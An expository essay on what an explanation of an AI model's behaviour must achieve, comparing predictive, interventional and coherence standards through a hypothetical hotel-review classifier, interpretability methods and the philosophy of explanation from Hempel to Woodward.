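# What an explanation of an AI model must do: prediction, intervention and coherence

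## Claims about why a model behaves as it does

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to find out what trained models have learned and why they behave as they do. It is needed because developers write a training procedure that sets millions or billions of numbers inside the model, but nobody writes down the method the finished model uses to sort a document or answer a question. Researchers who study the finished model make interpretability claims, which are statements about which parts or properties of a model make it behave as it does. Philosophers call the fact or behaviour that needs explaining the explanandum.

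Researchers disagree about how much evidence such a claim needs. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers often validate their methods by intuitive plausibility instead of rigorous testing.

### What a network computes

Suppose a travel company has a classifier, a neural network that labels hotel reviews positive or negative. It receives each review as a list of numbers that stand for the words. Each layer of the network takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing every value below zero with zero. The resulting list goes to the next layer. The final output is a single score, and the classifier prints "negative" if the score is below zero.

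The multipliers are the network's weights, which stay the same for every review once training has set them. Activations are the numbers that the layers produce while processing one review, so they change with the input. A unit, or neuron, is one position in a layer's list of activations.

The language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude have more elaborate layers, but the same description holds. Most are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running list of activations, the residual stream:

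stream after layer *n* = stream before layer *n* + attention output + MLP output

Attention heads mainly move information between tokens (words or pieces of words), and MLP blocks (multi-layer perceptrons) transform the information at each token. The model then outputs a probability for every possible next token. Because each component adds its output to a running total, researchers can ask how much each one contributed.

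A list of 1,000 activations is a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and a direction in that space is a combination of neurons in fixed proportions. Researchers often study directions because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. A common hypothesis, superposition, is that models encode more concepts than they have dimensions, so concepts must share neurons. Barez and colleagues caution that this hypothesis remains unproven for large language models.

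Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that some authors use "feature" for a pattern inside the network, while others use it for the thing in the input that the pattern stands for, such as a curve or positive sentiment. Authors who mean the inner pattern also disagree about what qualifies as a feature. Barez and colleagues require that it both predict a concept and have a causal effect on behaviour connected with that concept. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, count any subspace of the activations as a feature and require further evidence to establish what it means. The claim that a classifier has a negation feature can therefore be strong or nearly empty, depending on the definition. Below, "feature" means an inner pattern that researchers associate with a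 concept, whether or not anyone has tested its causal role.

### The researchers' tools

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a property from a network's activations, such as whether a sentence contains a negation. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations carry information about that property, but the network may never use that information.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and heavy use of the dictionary, so only a few entries are active for any one input. People or language models then label each entry by looking at the texts that activate it. These labels need care, since Joshi and colleagues cite work in which automatic labelling scored well even on random structure.

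A circuit is a subset of the network's components, with the connections between them, that researchers claim carries out a particular task. One well-known circuit in small transformers continues repeated sequences. When the input is A B C A B, one attention head first copies information about each token to the position after it. Another head then uses those copies to find what followed the earlier B, so the model predicts C.

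Ablation means switching off a component or replacing its activation with a neutral value, such as zero or its average. In activation patching, researchers take a component's activation from one input and insert it while the network processes another. In both cases, they then run the rest of the computation and measure the change in the output.

### Four things a claim can assert

A probe can support the most modest kind of claim, such as "Information about negation is present in this layer." Joshi and colleagues give a similar example from language models that refuse harmful requests. If activations in a layer correlate with refusal, an observer can decode refusal from that layer. This doesn't show that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer may hold something that influences both the activations and the refusal.

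To claim that a unit detects negation is to attribute a function to part of a model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt three conditions from the philosopher Harding for saying that activations represent a property. First, the activations must carry information about the property, which is the only condition a probe establishes. Second, the network must use that information, so that removing it harms performance on the relevant task. Third, the activations must be able to misrepresent the property, so if a researcher takes activations from a sentence with a negation and patches them in while the network processes a sentence without one, the network should become more likely to treat the second sentence as negated.

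The claim "The classifier called this review negative because of the negation" concerns a single verdict. It implies something about what the classifier would have done with the same review if it had responded differently to the negation. Joshi and colleagues place such counterfactual claims on the top rung of computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, above claims about the effects of interventions, which are above claims about correlation. Evidence from a lower rung doesn't by itself justify a claim on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues regard most counterfactual claims about language models as unverifiable without controlled supervision. Running the same input again with one activation changed shows how that change affects the output for that input. It doesn't show whether the activation represented negation or something that usually comes with negation, so the rerun alone can't establish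 that the verdict was due to negation.

The claim "The classifier tracks negation in order to tell complaints from praise" is an explanation by purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call such explanations telic and compare them to saying that the heart is for pumping blood. They exclude telic explanations from mechanistic interpretability, a term they reserve for step-by-step causal accounts. That definition doesn't settle whether a purpose can explain anything about a model.

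### One review, three standards

The classifier has labeled the review "The room was not clean" as negative. Someone inspects the last layer, notices that unit 41 is active when a review contains a negation, and claims that this unit is the reason for the label.

A predictive test checks whether an explanation correctly predicts what will happen in cases that weren't used to form it. Suppose a researcher gathers 1,000 new reviews and records the prediction that most of those that strongly activate unit 41 will be labeled negative. If 200 reviews activate it strongly and the classifier labels 180 of those negative, compared with 300 of the other 800, the claim passes. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) describes a real search of this sort in a sentiment network. It identified three filters, units that respond to short word patterns, that mattered for the sentence "this is not good" and whose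 contribution traced back to the words "not good". Running about 4,000 other sentences through the network then showed what else engaged the same filters. A single sentence could hardly have shown whether they were related to negation in general.

An intervention test changes the cause given in an explanation and checks whether the behaviour changes as predicted. On the original review, unit 41 has an activation of 2.0 and a weight of −1.5 into the final score, so it contributes −3.0. Everything else contributes +1.0, so the score is −2.0 and the label is negative. If a researcher ablates the unit by setting it to zero, the score becomes +1.0 and the label changes to positive. Patching in the activation from "The room was clean", say 0.2, gives a score of +0.7 and also changes the label to positive. If everything else had contributed −4.0, the label would have stayed negative both times,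 and the claim that unit 41 was the reason for it would have failed, although the unit would still have lowered the score.

Removing part of a model to test an explanation often gives an unclear result. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) reports an experiment that removed directions associated with emotions from a language model with half a billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights). The model then judged the sentiment of 600 sentences. Its accuracy fell from 90.00% to 89.15%, a drop of 0.85 points. Removing random directions instead lowered accuracy to 89.81% on average over 50 tries. Removing the emotion directions therefore lowered accuracy by 0.66 points more than removing random ones, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 1.49, so the emotion directions may have mattered a little for this task or not at all.

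The coherence criterion rates an explanation by how well it fits together, unifies separate facts and agrees with what people already believe. The explanation of Unit 41 as a negation detector could also rate well here. Suppose the company knows that its classifier wrongly marks "The stay could not have been better" as negative, that it also makes mistakes on "not bad", and that unhappy guests use more negations than happy ones. A negation detector that pushes towards "negative" would make sense of all three facts. It would also fit with a neuron described in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023). That neuron, in OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 small, activates on negative words after a contraction of "not", though the paper presents this and similar examples as anecdotal.

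After a small change to the model's wiring, the claim about unit 41 can meet the standards of prediction and coherence but fail the standard of intervention. If the weight from unit 41 to the score were zero and another unit determined the score instead, unit 41 would still predict the label, because guests who write "not" are mostly complaining. The explanation about negation would also still fit every fact the company knows. But ablating unit 41 would not change the score, because the claim identifies the wrong unit.

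With the weight restored to −1.5, the classifier can be tested on reviews of a hotel that guests liked, which contain sentences like "We did not want to leave" amid a good deal of praise. The praise outweighs the unit, so the unit's activity no longer predicts a negative label. Ablating the unit still has the same effect on the original review. The claim therefore explains the classifier's verdict on that review but does not reliably predict its verdicts on others.

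An explanation can also succeed at prediction and intervention but fail on coherence. Suppose the company's engineers know that the classifier ignores word order and adds up a value for each word. Unit 41 responds to the word "not", predicts the label and flips it when ablated. But a system that ignores word order cannot connect "not" with the word it negates, so the claim that the unit detects negation conflicts with what the engineers know about the design. It would be better to say that the unit responds to the word "not". The engineers can spot the mistake at once, without running tests on "never" or "hardly", which would probably have exposed it eventually.

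### Plausible and faithful explanations

People often judge an explanation by whether they find it convincing, rather than by any of these three standards. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call this plausibility. They contrast it with faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the way the model reached its output. Their example of the danger is a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation of it, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

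An explanation can be useful without being faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want tests of faithfulness to exclude human judgement of an explanation's quality. They also doubt that any explanation will be perfectly faithful, since explanations lose information by simplifying, and they prefer to speak of degrees of faithfulness.

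Coherence differs from plausibility in that it is a relation between an explanation and a body of facts and beliefs, which people can check and can misjudge. But an explanation that connects many otherwise unexplained facts is usually convincing, and the zero-weight version of unit 41 shows that such an explanation can be false of the network.

Researchers also disagree to some extent about what faithfulness requires. On a behavioural reading, an explanation is faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require the explanation's intermediate steps to match the model's activations at the corresponding layers. The difference matters because two classifiers could agree on every review while one relies on unit 41 and the other on a count of rude words. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation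 problem, because researchers can assess it only through proxies that rest on different assumptions and may produce different results.

### An unusual object of study

Neural networks are poorly understood, even though they are much easier to examine than brains. A neuroscientist can record from only some of the cells in a living brain and can't run the same moment twice. Someone who has a network's weights can read every activation exactly, change any of them and run the same input again with everything else unchanged. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this to a physicist who could measure and move every atom at will. But the activations are unlabelled, and even a complete record of them falls far short of an explanation. People who reach a model only through a company's chat service usually can't see or alter its activations.

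This situation makes two older questions about explanation more pressing. The first is whether an explanation may give up predictive power for coherence. The philosopher Carl Hempel held that a good explanation would have let us expect the event, which largely rules this out, but some explanations by function or by mathematical structure seem to explain a great deal while predicting little. The second is whether a claim about a model must pass an intervention test before it is accepted, as the philosopher James Woodward's view of explanation as answering what-if questions might suggest. This requirement would be impossible to meet for the causes of a war or the death of a star if it meant actually carrying out the experiment. For unit 41, the experiment is just setting one number to zero and running the review again, and interpretability researchers still disagree about whether to require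 it.

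## Prediction as a test

*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) argues that a good explanation would have let us expect the event. It treats an explanation as an argument whose conclusion is a description of the event. Most philosophers now reject this model as a general theory of explanation, but its link between explaining and predicting is still the natural place to start.

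### The deductive-nomological model

Their opening example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly before it rises, because the glass warms and expands first, which gives the mercury more room. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than glass does, and the column climbs. The explanation combines particular conditions (the thermometer is a glass tube partly full of mercury, and it is in hot water) with general laws about how glass and mercury expand and how slowly glass conducts heat. Together, the conditions and laws entail that the mercury will drop and then rise.

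The general pattern is:

C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ (particular conditions)

L₁, L₂, …, Lᵣ (general laws)

therefore E (the explanandum)

Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model, from the Greek *nomos*, "law". Hempel and Oppenheim call the conditions and laws together the explanans, and they set four requirements. E must follow logically from the explanans. The explanans must contain general laws that are needed for the deduction. It must be testable by experiment or observation, at least in principle. It must also be true. Hempel and Oppenheim considered requiring only strong evidence for the explanans, but then an account could be a correct explanation only until new evidence came in. They thought it more sensible to say that such an account had never been correct.

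An argument of this form explains E if we already know that E happened, and predicts E if we derive it beforehand. Hempel and Oppenheim conclude that an explanation isn't fully adequate unless its premises, if known in time, could have been used to predict the event. Philosophers later called this the symmetry thesis. People who accept it in full also hold the converse, that any argument of this form that successfully predicts an event will explain it afterwards.

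Neural networks satisfy the model almost too easily. The weights and the words of a review are particular conditions, and the rule for computing each layer behaves much like a law. From these, anyone with a computer can deduce the hotel classifier's score of −2.0 for "The room was not clean". If the rule counts as a law, a printout of every multiplication meets all four requirements. But someone who reads the printout still won't know which multiplications mattered, or whether negation affected the score.

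### The flagpole and the barometer

Suppose a 15-foot flagpole casts a 20-foot shadow when the sun is about 37 degrees above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the pole's height equals the shadow's length times the tangent of the sun's angle, which is 0.75. From the height and the angle, we can deduce that the shadow is 15 ÷ 0.75 = 20 feet long, and this seems a good explanation of the shadow. From the shadow and the angle, we can also deduce that the pole is 20 × 0.75 = 15 feet tall. This argument also has true premises and uses the same laws, but it doesn't explain the pole's height, which somebody presumably chose.

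The barometer shows a different problem. A falling barometer is a good sign of rain, so we can deduce the rain from the reading and a generalisation that links the two. But the reading doesn't explain the rain, because falling air pressure causes both. A defender of Hempel might reasonably reply that "rain follows a falling barometer" isn't a real law, since barometers break. That reply doesn't work for the flagpole, because the laws of optics are real laws.

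Successful prediction isn't sufficient for explanation. In a network, a researcher can often work out from a late layer what an early layer contained, but the late layer can't explain the early one, since the computation runs the other way. A probe can also decode refusal from a layer that plays no part in refusing, just as a barometer can predict a storm without causing it. In both cases the predictions can be excellent, and collecting more ordinary examples would only confirm their accuracy.

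### Whether an explanation has to predict

It's harder to say whether prediction is necessary. Hempel and Oppenheim discuss a car that turned over because a tyre burst at high speed. Nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst tyre alone, since plenty of cars with burst tyres stay upright. They reply that the explanation is incomplete because it leaves out the laws and most of the conditions, such as the road surface and how the driver steered. In their view, a complete explanation would have allowed the prediction.

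This reply works well when we say that a lump of sugar disappeared because someone put it in hot tea, since we could easily fill in the rest. Hempel and Oppenheim admit that we usually can't do so when a critic explains an artist's style by a neurosis, and conclude that such an account at best points to a correlation and a direction for research. Someone who thinks that the burst tyre fully explains the accident will find this too strict. The disagreement is about whether an explanation is what people actually offer or the ideal argument they could offer if they knew everything relevant.

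Improbable outcomes are a harder case, because there may be no missing information that would make them predictable. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Scientific Explanation*, a cat dies after somebody introduces a radioactive source and an atom decays. Suppose the chance of this was 5%. Hempel later allowed explanations that use statistical laws, but only if they made the event highly probable, which would rule this one out. Yet the source seems to explain the death. Under a rough alternative condition given with the example, an explanation doesn't need to make the death highly probable. It is enough that the cat would have survived without the source and that the source has some chance of killing on other occasions too.

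Language models often produce improbable outcomes, because chat services commonly pick each next token at random according to the model's probabilities. A rude word with a probability of 2% will turn up now and then. An explanation of the model might show why the probability was 2% instead of 0.01%, and it might predict that the word will appear in about 20 of 1,000 reruns. But even the best explanation of the network can't explain why the word appeared in a particular run, because that depended on the random draw.

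Critics of the symmetry thesis also drew on evolutionary biology. The philosopher Michael Scriven argued in 1959 that its task is to explain, not to predict. By the late 1960s most philosophers had abandoned the thesis. Hempel and Oppenheim had written that scientific explanation is important because of its predictive force, but Hempel cut that paragraph when he reprinted their article in 1965.

### Douglas's weaker requirement

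Heather Douglas argues in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* (2009) that philosophers went too far when they dropped prediction altogether. She accepts that the symmetry thesis is false. She proposes that an explanation doesn't need to have predicted the event it explains, but should help us generate new predictions that we can use to test it.

Douglas starts from the purpose of explanations. People need them because the world is too complicated to think about all at once, and explanations help them organise it and work out what should happen in the next case. A being that could already predict everything might not need them. The feeling of understanding is a poor guide to whether an explanation is right. Douglas cites the philosopher J. D. Trout, who argues that the feeling can come entirely from biases such as overconfidence and hindsight. People can instead check an explanation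 by testing the new predictions it produces.

The proposal also explains why philosophers never agreed on a single form of explanation. Explanations can cite laws, trace causes, describe mechanisms or unify separate facts, and all of these can lead to new predictions. The predictions don't have to follow by strict deduction, since a scientist can instead think through how a mechanism should behave in a slightly different setting.

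Douglas has good replies to the cases that discredited the symmetry thesis. She uses "prediction" to mean a claim about something the predictor doesn't yet know, whether or not it has already happened. Evolutionary theory therefore predicts which fossils will turn up in rocks of a given age, that no human remains will lie alongside a *Tyrannosaurus*, and how similar the genes of different species will be. The big bang happened once, but explanations of it had implications for the background radiation that astronomers could measure. By contrast, explaining an event as the work of a fairy who will never come back gives us nothing to look for. Kipling's story about how the leopard got its spots doesn't either, unless we should expect other animals to acquire spots in the same way.

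The same reasoning applies to the cat. We can expect about 50 deaths in 1,000 similar boxes with a source and hardly any in boxes without one, although nobody could have known from the source that this particular cat would die.

Joshua Epstein argued in 2008 that a model's capacity to predict should count for little when we judge it as an explanation. *Contra Epstein, Good Explanations Predict* (2009) objects that this goes against centuries of scientific practice. It traces the view to a mistaken fear that simulations of interacting agents need defending because they don't necessarily forecast real events. On Douglas's proposal they wouldn't need that defence, because a model that fails to forecast the next riot can still lead to predictions that somebody can check.

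The main weakness in the proposal is that the barometer also produces new predictions, most of which come true. Douglas would have us investigate how low pressure causes rain, learn that temperature and moisture also matter, and so improve our predictions. This favours air pressure over the barometer, but the clearest difference appears only in unusual situations, so ordinary weather records wouldn't reveal it. If someone puts the barometer in a chamber and pumps out the air, for example, the reading falls but no rain follows.

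### Predicting data and accommodating it

A theory accommodates a fact if its author used that fact to build the theory, and predicts it otherwise. Many people think predicted facts support a theory more strongly than accommodated ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a thought experiment by the philosopher Patrick Maher. Ruth watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Sam writes down 100 results in advance, also ending in heads, and gets the first 99 right. Most of us would trust Sam much more about the last toss, since he apparently has some method that works. But as Marc Lange pointed out, if the tosses had simply alternated between tails and heads, we would trust Ruth about as much as Sam. Our trust depends on whether something ties the results together, and Sam's success was a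 sign that something did.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, offer a more practical reason to care whether a theory predicted the data or was built to fit them. Real measurements contain errors, so even a good theory will almost never fit them perfectly. A theory that fits too well has probably captured some of the errors, which statisticians call overfitting, and it will do worse on new data. Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny builds her theory from part of the data and then predicts the rest accurately, while Annie builds hers from all of it. If we know nothing else about the theories, Penny's success is evidence that she didn't overfit, and we have no such evidence about Annie.

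Sometimes we can check for overfitting directly. Hitchcock and Sober use a score from the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which estimates how well a type of curve will predict new data:

score = log(probability of the data under the best-fitting curve of that type) − number of adjustable parameters

Suppose a straight line with two parameters gives the data a log probability of −50, and a wavy curve with nine parameters gives it −46. The curve fits better, but subtracting one for each parameter gives the line a score of −52 and the curve −55, so the line is the better choice. Once we have these scores, it no longer matters which hypothesis predicted the data and which was fitted to it afterwards. Hitchcock and Sober therefore suggest that accommodation, or fitting a hypothesis to data already known, is a bad method only when it fails to guard against overfitting.

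Claims about neurons add a complication because nobody can count the adjustable parameters in an English sentence. A description like "activates on complaints about cleanliness, except in reviews of hostels" could capture a real pattern, or the exception could have been added just to fit three awkward examples. The obvious way to find out is to test the description on new text.

Testing on new text also helps rule out units that passed by chance. Suppose a researcher searches 10,000 units for one that tracks negation, using a test that an irrelevant unit passes 1% of the time. About 100 irrelevant units will pass. If the researcher repeats the test on fresh sentences, only about one of those 100 should pass again. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test of a hypothesis severe if the hypothesis would probably have failed if it were false. A researcher who has only picked a hypothesis out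 of thousands because it fitted hasn't yet tested it severely.

### Scoring a description of a neuron

Bills and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, turned this idea into an automatic procedure. They used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to describe neurons in the much smaller GPT-2 XL. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run a large amount of text through GPT-2 XL and record the neuron's activation at every token.
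2. Show GPT-4 some passages where the neuron was most active, with the activations rescaled to run from 0 to 10, and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
3. Give GPT-4 the description and other passages, without the real activations, and have it guess the activation at each token.
4. Compute the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. This is the description's score, where 1 is perfect and 0 means that the guesses were no help.

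Suppose the description of unit 41 is "negation", but the unit in fact responds mainly to the word "not". On the five words of "The pool was not heated", suppose the real activations are 0, 0, 0, 8 and 2, and the guesses are 0, 0, 0, 10 and 0. The correlation is 0.97. If the test also includes "I never slept", where the real activations are all zero but the guesses are 0, 10 and 0, the correlation over all eight words falls to 0.60. The same wrong description can therefore score well or poorly, depending on whether the test passages include cases where it fails.

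Bills and colleagues scored descriptions for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL's MLP blocks. Just over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, and most scored far lower. A score may be low because the neuron responds to several unrelated things, because the description is bad, or because GPT-4 guessed badly from a good description.

Even the high scores were less impressive than they looked. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested some of the best-scoring descriptions in two ways. For the observational test, they took a description to mean that the neuron activates on all texts that involve a concept and on no others. A description fails this test if the neuron stays inactive on half the relevant texts, or if it also activates on many irrelevant ones. For the intervention test, they took the description to mean that the model uses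 the neuron to represent the concept. They changed the neuron's activation and checked whether the model's output changed as one would expect from the concept.

The descriptions had high error rates on the observational test, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the required kind. The errors mean that the descriptions were inaccurate about when the neurons activate, which a predictive test with better-chosen passages can detect. Such a test can't detect the missing effect, because a description could be perfectly accurate about when a neuron activates even if the neuron lacks that effect. The missing effect may not indicate a problem, however, if the model spreads a concept over many neurons and changing one of them makes little difference.

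### High scores in random networks

A high score does not by itself show that researchers have found something the model learned. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap and colleagues (2025) compared trained models from the Pythia family of language models, which have between 70 million and about 7 billion parameters, with versions that had random weights. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of both, had a language model describe the dictionary entries, and scored the descriptions by how well they predicted where the entries would be active. The random networks, which had learned nothing, scored similarly to the trained ones across model sizes and layers.

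The scores may still have been correct. A network with random weights still turns different words into different activations, so a dictionary entry may well be active only on the word "hotel", and the description "the word 'hotel'" would then predict its activations correctly. But the score doesn't show whether training contributed to this, or whether the network does anything useful with the word. Before attributing a feature to a trained model, researchers should therefore at least compare the feature's score with scores from a random network, much as the emotion experiment on 600 sentences compared its chosen directions with random ones.

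### Networks that predict the brain

Neuroscientists have a similar dispute, but in theirs the network is the proposed explanation. Networks trained to recognise images can predict how cells in the ventral visual stream, a chain of brain areas involved in recognising objects, will respond to new pictures. They do this much better than traditional models of vision. Researchers usually make the predictions with a linear regression, which finds the weighted sum of the network's activations that best matches each cell's firing rate.

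According to Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, some researchers think that a deep neural network explains the visual system because it captures the system's organisation in a simplified form that we can run. Others think it merely predicts, and that we risk explaining one thing we don't understand with another. Colaço and colleagues consider the question too vague to answer until someone specifies what the network should explain (object recognition, say, or the responses of particular cells) and which of its properties the brain supposedly shares. For example, some modellers think that successive layers correspond to successive brain areas, but nobody thinks that an area has as many cells as the matching layer has units.

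The claim that a network's layers match stages of the visual system can fail even when the network predicts brain activity well. Colaço and colleagues cite a test by Sexton and Love, who mapped recorded brain activity onto a network's activations to see how well the network could still categorise images. Even activity from early visual areas reproduced the network's performance only when they mapped it to a late layer. This counts against a layer-by-layer match, which a good regression score alone couldn't have ruled out. The network might still resemble the visual system in some other way.

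### Rivals that make the same predictions

The same gap between predicting and explaining appears when researchers use language models to account for human choices. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, points out that a person's choices between gambles might fit risk aversion, a special dislike of losses, a simple rule of thumb or some mixture of these. A language model could predict the choices from correlations and then give a persuasive account based on any of these. Wang therefore asks researchers to specify what they claim to explain and to find evidence that a model couldn't produce just by predicting choices and giving persuasive accounts of them. If the claim is that people dislike losses, for example, researchers can describe the same gamble as a gain or as a loss and see whether the choices shift.

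Well-chosen predictions can separate many rival explanations. The sentence "I never slept" was enough to separate "negation" from "the word 'not'". Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) think explanations of computation should answer what-if questions, but in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* they still hold that generalisation and prediction are the most fruitful way to study such explanations.

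But some rival explanations make the same predictions on every ordinary input. In the version of the classifier where unit 41 has no influence on the score, suppose its activation on every possible review equals that of unit 12, which does influence the score. The claim that unit 41 decides the verdict then predicts the same labels as the claim that unit 12 decides it, so testing more reviews wouldn't help anyone choose between them. The two claims disagree only about what would happen if someone set one of the units to zero and left the other alone.

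## Intervention as a test

In the altered classifier, where unit 41 has a weight of zero, units 41 and 12 have the same activation on every review, but only unit 12 affects the score. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, bases his account of explanation on this kind of difference. In his view, we explain something by citing factors that would change it if we intervened on them, and by showing how it would change. An explanation therefore lets us answer what-if questions about how the thing being explained would differ if those factors were different.

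### What-if questions

Woodward's main example is a long, straight wire with positive charge spread evenly along it. A physicist treats the wire as a row of tiny charges, uses Coulomb's law to work out the electric field from each one, and adds up the results:

E = λ / (2πε₀r)

Here E is the strength of the field, λ is the charge per unit of length, r is the distance from the wire and ε₀ is a constant. This is a deduction from a law, as Hempel wanted, but Woodward thinks it explains the field because it shows that doubling the charge would double the field and that moving twice as far away would halve it. The physicist can also add up the charges in the same way to work out the field of a wire bent into a circle, or of a charged sphere. The derivation also shows what doesn't matter, such as whether the wire is copper or iron.

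Woodward holds that an explanation must answer a range of such questions, and that answering them is enough to explain. This rules out some deductions that Hempel's model accepts as explanations. In an example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, a man takes birth control pills and doesn't become pregnant. We can deduce this from the true generalisation that men who take the pills never become pregnant, but he wouldn't have become pregnant without them either. Woodward's account also shows why the flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow and not the reverse. Sawing three feet off the pole would shorten the shadow from 20 feet to 16, but shortening the shadow by shining a lamp on its far end wouldn't change the pole's height.

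The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* has an algebraic version of the problem with units 41 and 12. With numbers in place of its letters, suppose that

Y = 2X + U
Z = X + 3Y + V

where U and V stand for influences that nobody measured. Substituting the equation for Y into the equation for Z gives Z = 7X + W, where W is 3U + V. Someone who only observes X, Y and Z can't tell which equation for Z describes the causes, because both fit all the data. But if Y is a cause of Z, raising Y by 1 will raise Z by 3. If Z depends only on X and W, raising Y will leave Z where it was.

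### What counts as an intervention

In one sense, the storm depends on the barometer. If the reading had been higher, the air pressure would probably have been higher too, and there would have been no storm. Woodward excludes this kind of dependence by asking only what would happen if an intervention changed the reading. The encyclopedia lists four conditions for an intervention from his later work. Suppose we want to know whether X causes Y, and I is whatever we use to change X.

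1. I must be the only thing that sets X. Someone who presses lightly on the barometer's needle while the air pressure still moves it breaks this condition, and the reading will still go along with the weather.
2. I must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. A doctor who gives patients a useless drug may speed up their recovery just by making them expect to get better.
3. Nothing that causes I may affect Y by a route that bypasses X. If an experimenter checks the air pressure before deciding where to set the needle, low settings may well come before storms, although the needle does nothing.
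4. I must leave all other causes of Y as they were, except those on the path from I through X to Y. A gardener who dissolves fertiliser in extra water changes two causes of growth at once.

The conditions overlap, since the gardener's extra water is also a route that bypasses the fertiliser. Woodward's 1997 version also requires that the intervention I be uncorrelated with other causes of Y, which excludes a gardener who, by chance, fertilised the pots in the sunniest spots.

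Without the exception for causes along the path, only direct causes would count as causes. Fertiliser, for example, works by changing the nitrogen in the soil, so an intervention on the fertiliser must be allowed to change the nitrogen too.

In a network, a researcher can meet these conditions by overwriting an activation. When a program sets unit 41 to zero, the earlier layers stay the same but no longer determine its value, and any effect on the score runs through the unit. The researcher could still go wrong by zeroing the unit only on reviews from unhappy guests and comparing their labels with everyone else's. If the program instead adds 1 to the activation, the earlier layers still help to set the value, so this fails the condition that I alone sets X. It does meet Woodward's 1997 version, which requires only that the change in X be entirely due to I.

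Judea Pearl writes do(X = x) for an intervention. He represents it by deleting the equation that normally determines X, putting X = x in its place and leaving all the other equations alone. Suppose storms follow 80% of low barometer readings but occur on only 20% of days. The probability of a storm given a low reading is 0.8. The probability of a storm given do(low reading) is only 0.2, because forcing the needle down tells us nothing about the air. The effect of changing X from x′ to x in circumstances B is:

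effect = Y under do(X = x) in B − Y under do(X = x′) in B

In the original classifier, unit 41 has a weight of −1.5. Raising the unit from 0 to 2.0 on "The room was not clean" lowers the score from +1.0 to −2.0, an effect of −3.0. Because the final score is a sum, the same change has the same effect on every review. A change made earlier in the network, where nonlinear functions follow, might have a large effect on one review and none on another.

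Critics complain that the account is circular, since the conditions use words such as "cause" and "affect". Woodward agrees that he can't define causation without using causal terms. But he points out that we don't need to know whether X causes Y to tell whether something is an intervention on X. For example, a doctor testing a drug needs to know about placebo effects and what else helps patients recover, but not whether the drug works.

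### Invariance

We can use a generalisation to answer what-if questions only if it still holds when conditions change. Woodward calls a generalisation invariant under a class of interventions if it continues to hold when those interventions change the conditions it mentions, and if we can use it to work out how the outcome would respond. "All the coins in my pocket are dimes" stays true when the weather changes, as almost any accidental truth would. But it isn't invariant in Woodward's sense, because putting a penny in the pocket would make it false rather than turn the penny into a dime.

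The wire shows why a generalisation that holds over more changes explains more. The formula for the wire's field still holds when someone changes the charge or the distance, but fails when they bend the wire into a circle. Coulomb's law still holds for the bent wire, so we can use it to calculate the new field. We can also use it to answer every question we could answer with the formula, and many others.

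For Woodward, an invariant generalisation doesn't have to be a law of nature, so sciences with few laws, such as economics, can still explain things. It doesn't have to apply widely either, and a generalisation that does apply widely may not be invariant. "People who write 'not' in a review are usually complaining" might be true of every booking site in the world, but it would become false if hotels persuaded happy guests to write "not" more often.

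Similarly, in the classifier example, the claim that "reviews that strongly activate unit 41 get a negative label" fails when someone adds enough praise to the review. The claim that "each extra point of activation in unit 41 lowers the score by 1.5" still holds when someone adds praise or changes the activation by any amount, and fails only if someone changes the weight. It therefore explains both mixed reviews and plain complaints.

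### Explaining without experimenting

On Woodward's account, an explanation contains information about what would happen under interventions. It doesn't follow that somebody must have carried out those interventions before we have an explanation, although people often make this inference. That claim is about evidence, whereas Woodward's account is about what an explanation contains.

Woodward treats human experiments only as a helpful way to picture interventions. A natural process can count as an intervention if it meets the conditions, and some of the relevant interventions may be physically impossible. For example, the moon's gravity explains the tides although nobody can move the moon, and we can calculate that the tide-raising force would fall to an eighth if the moon were twice as far away.

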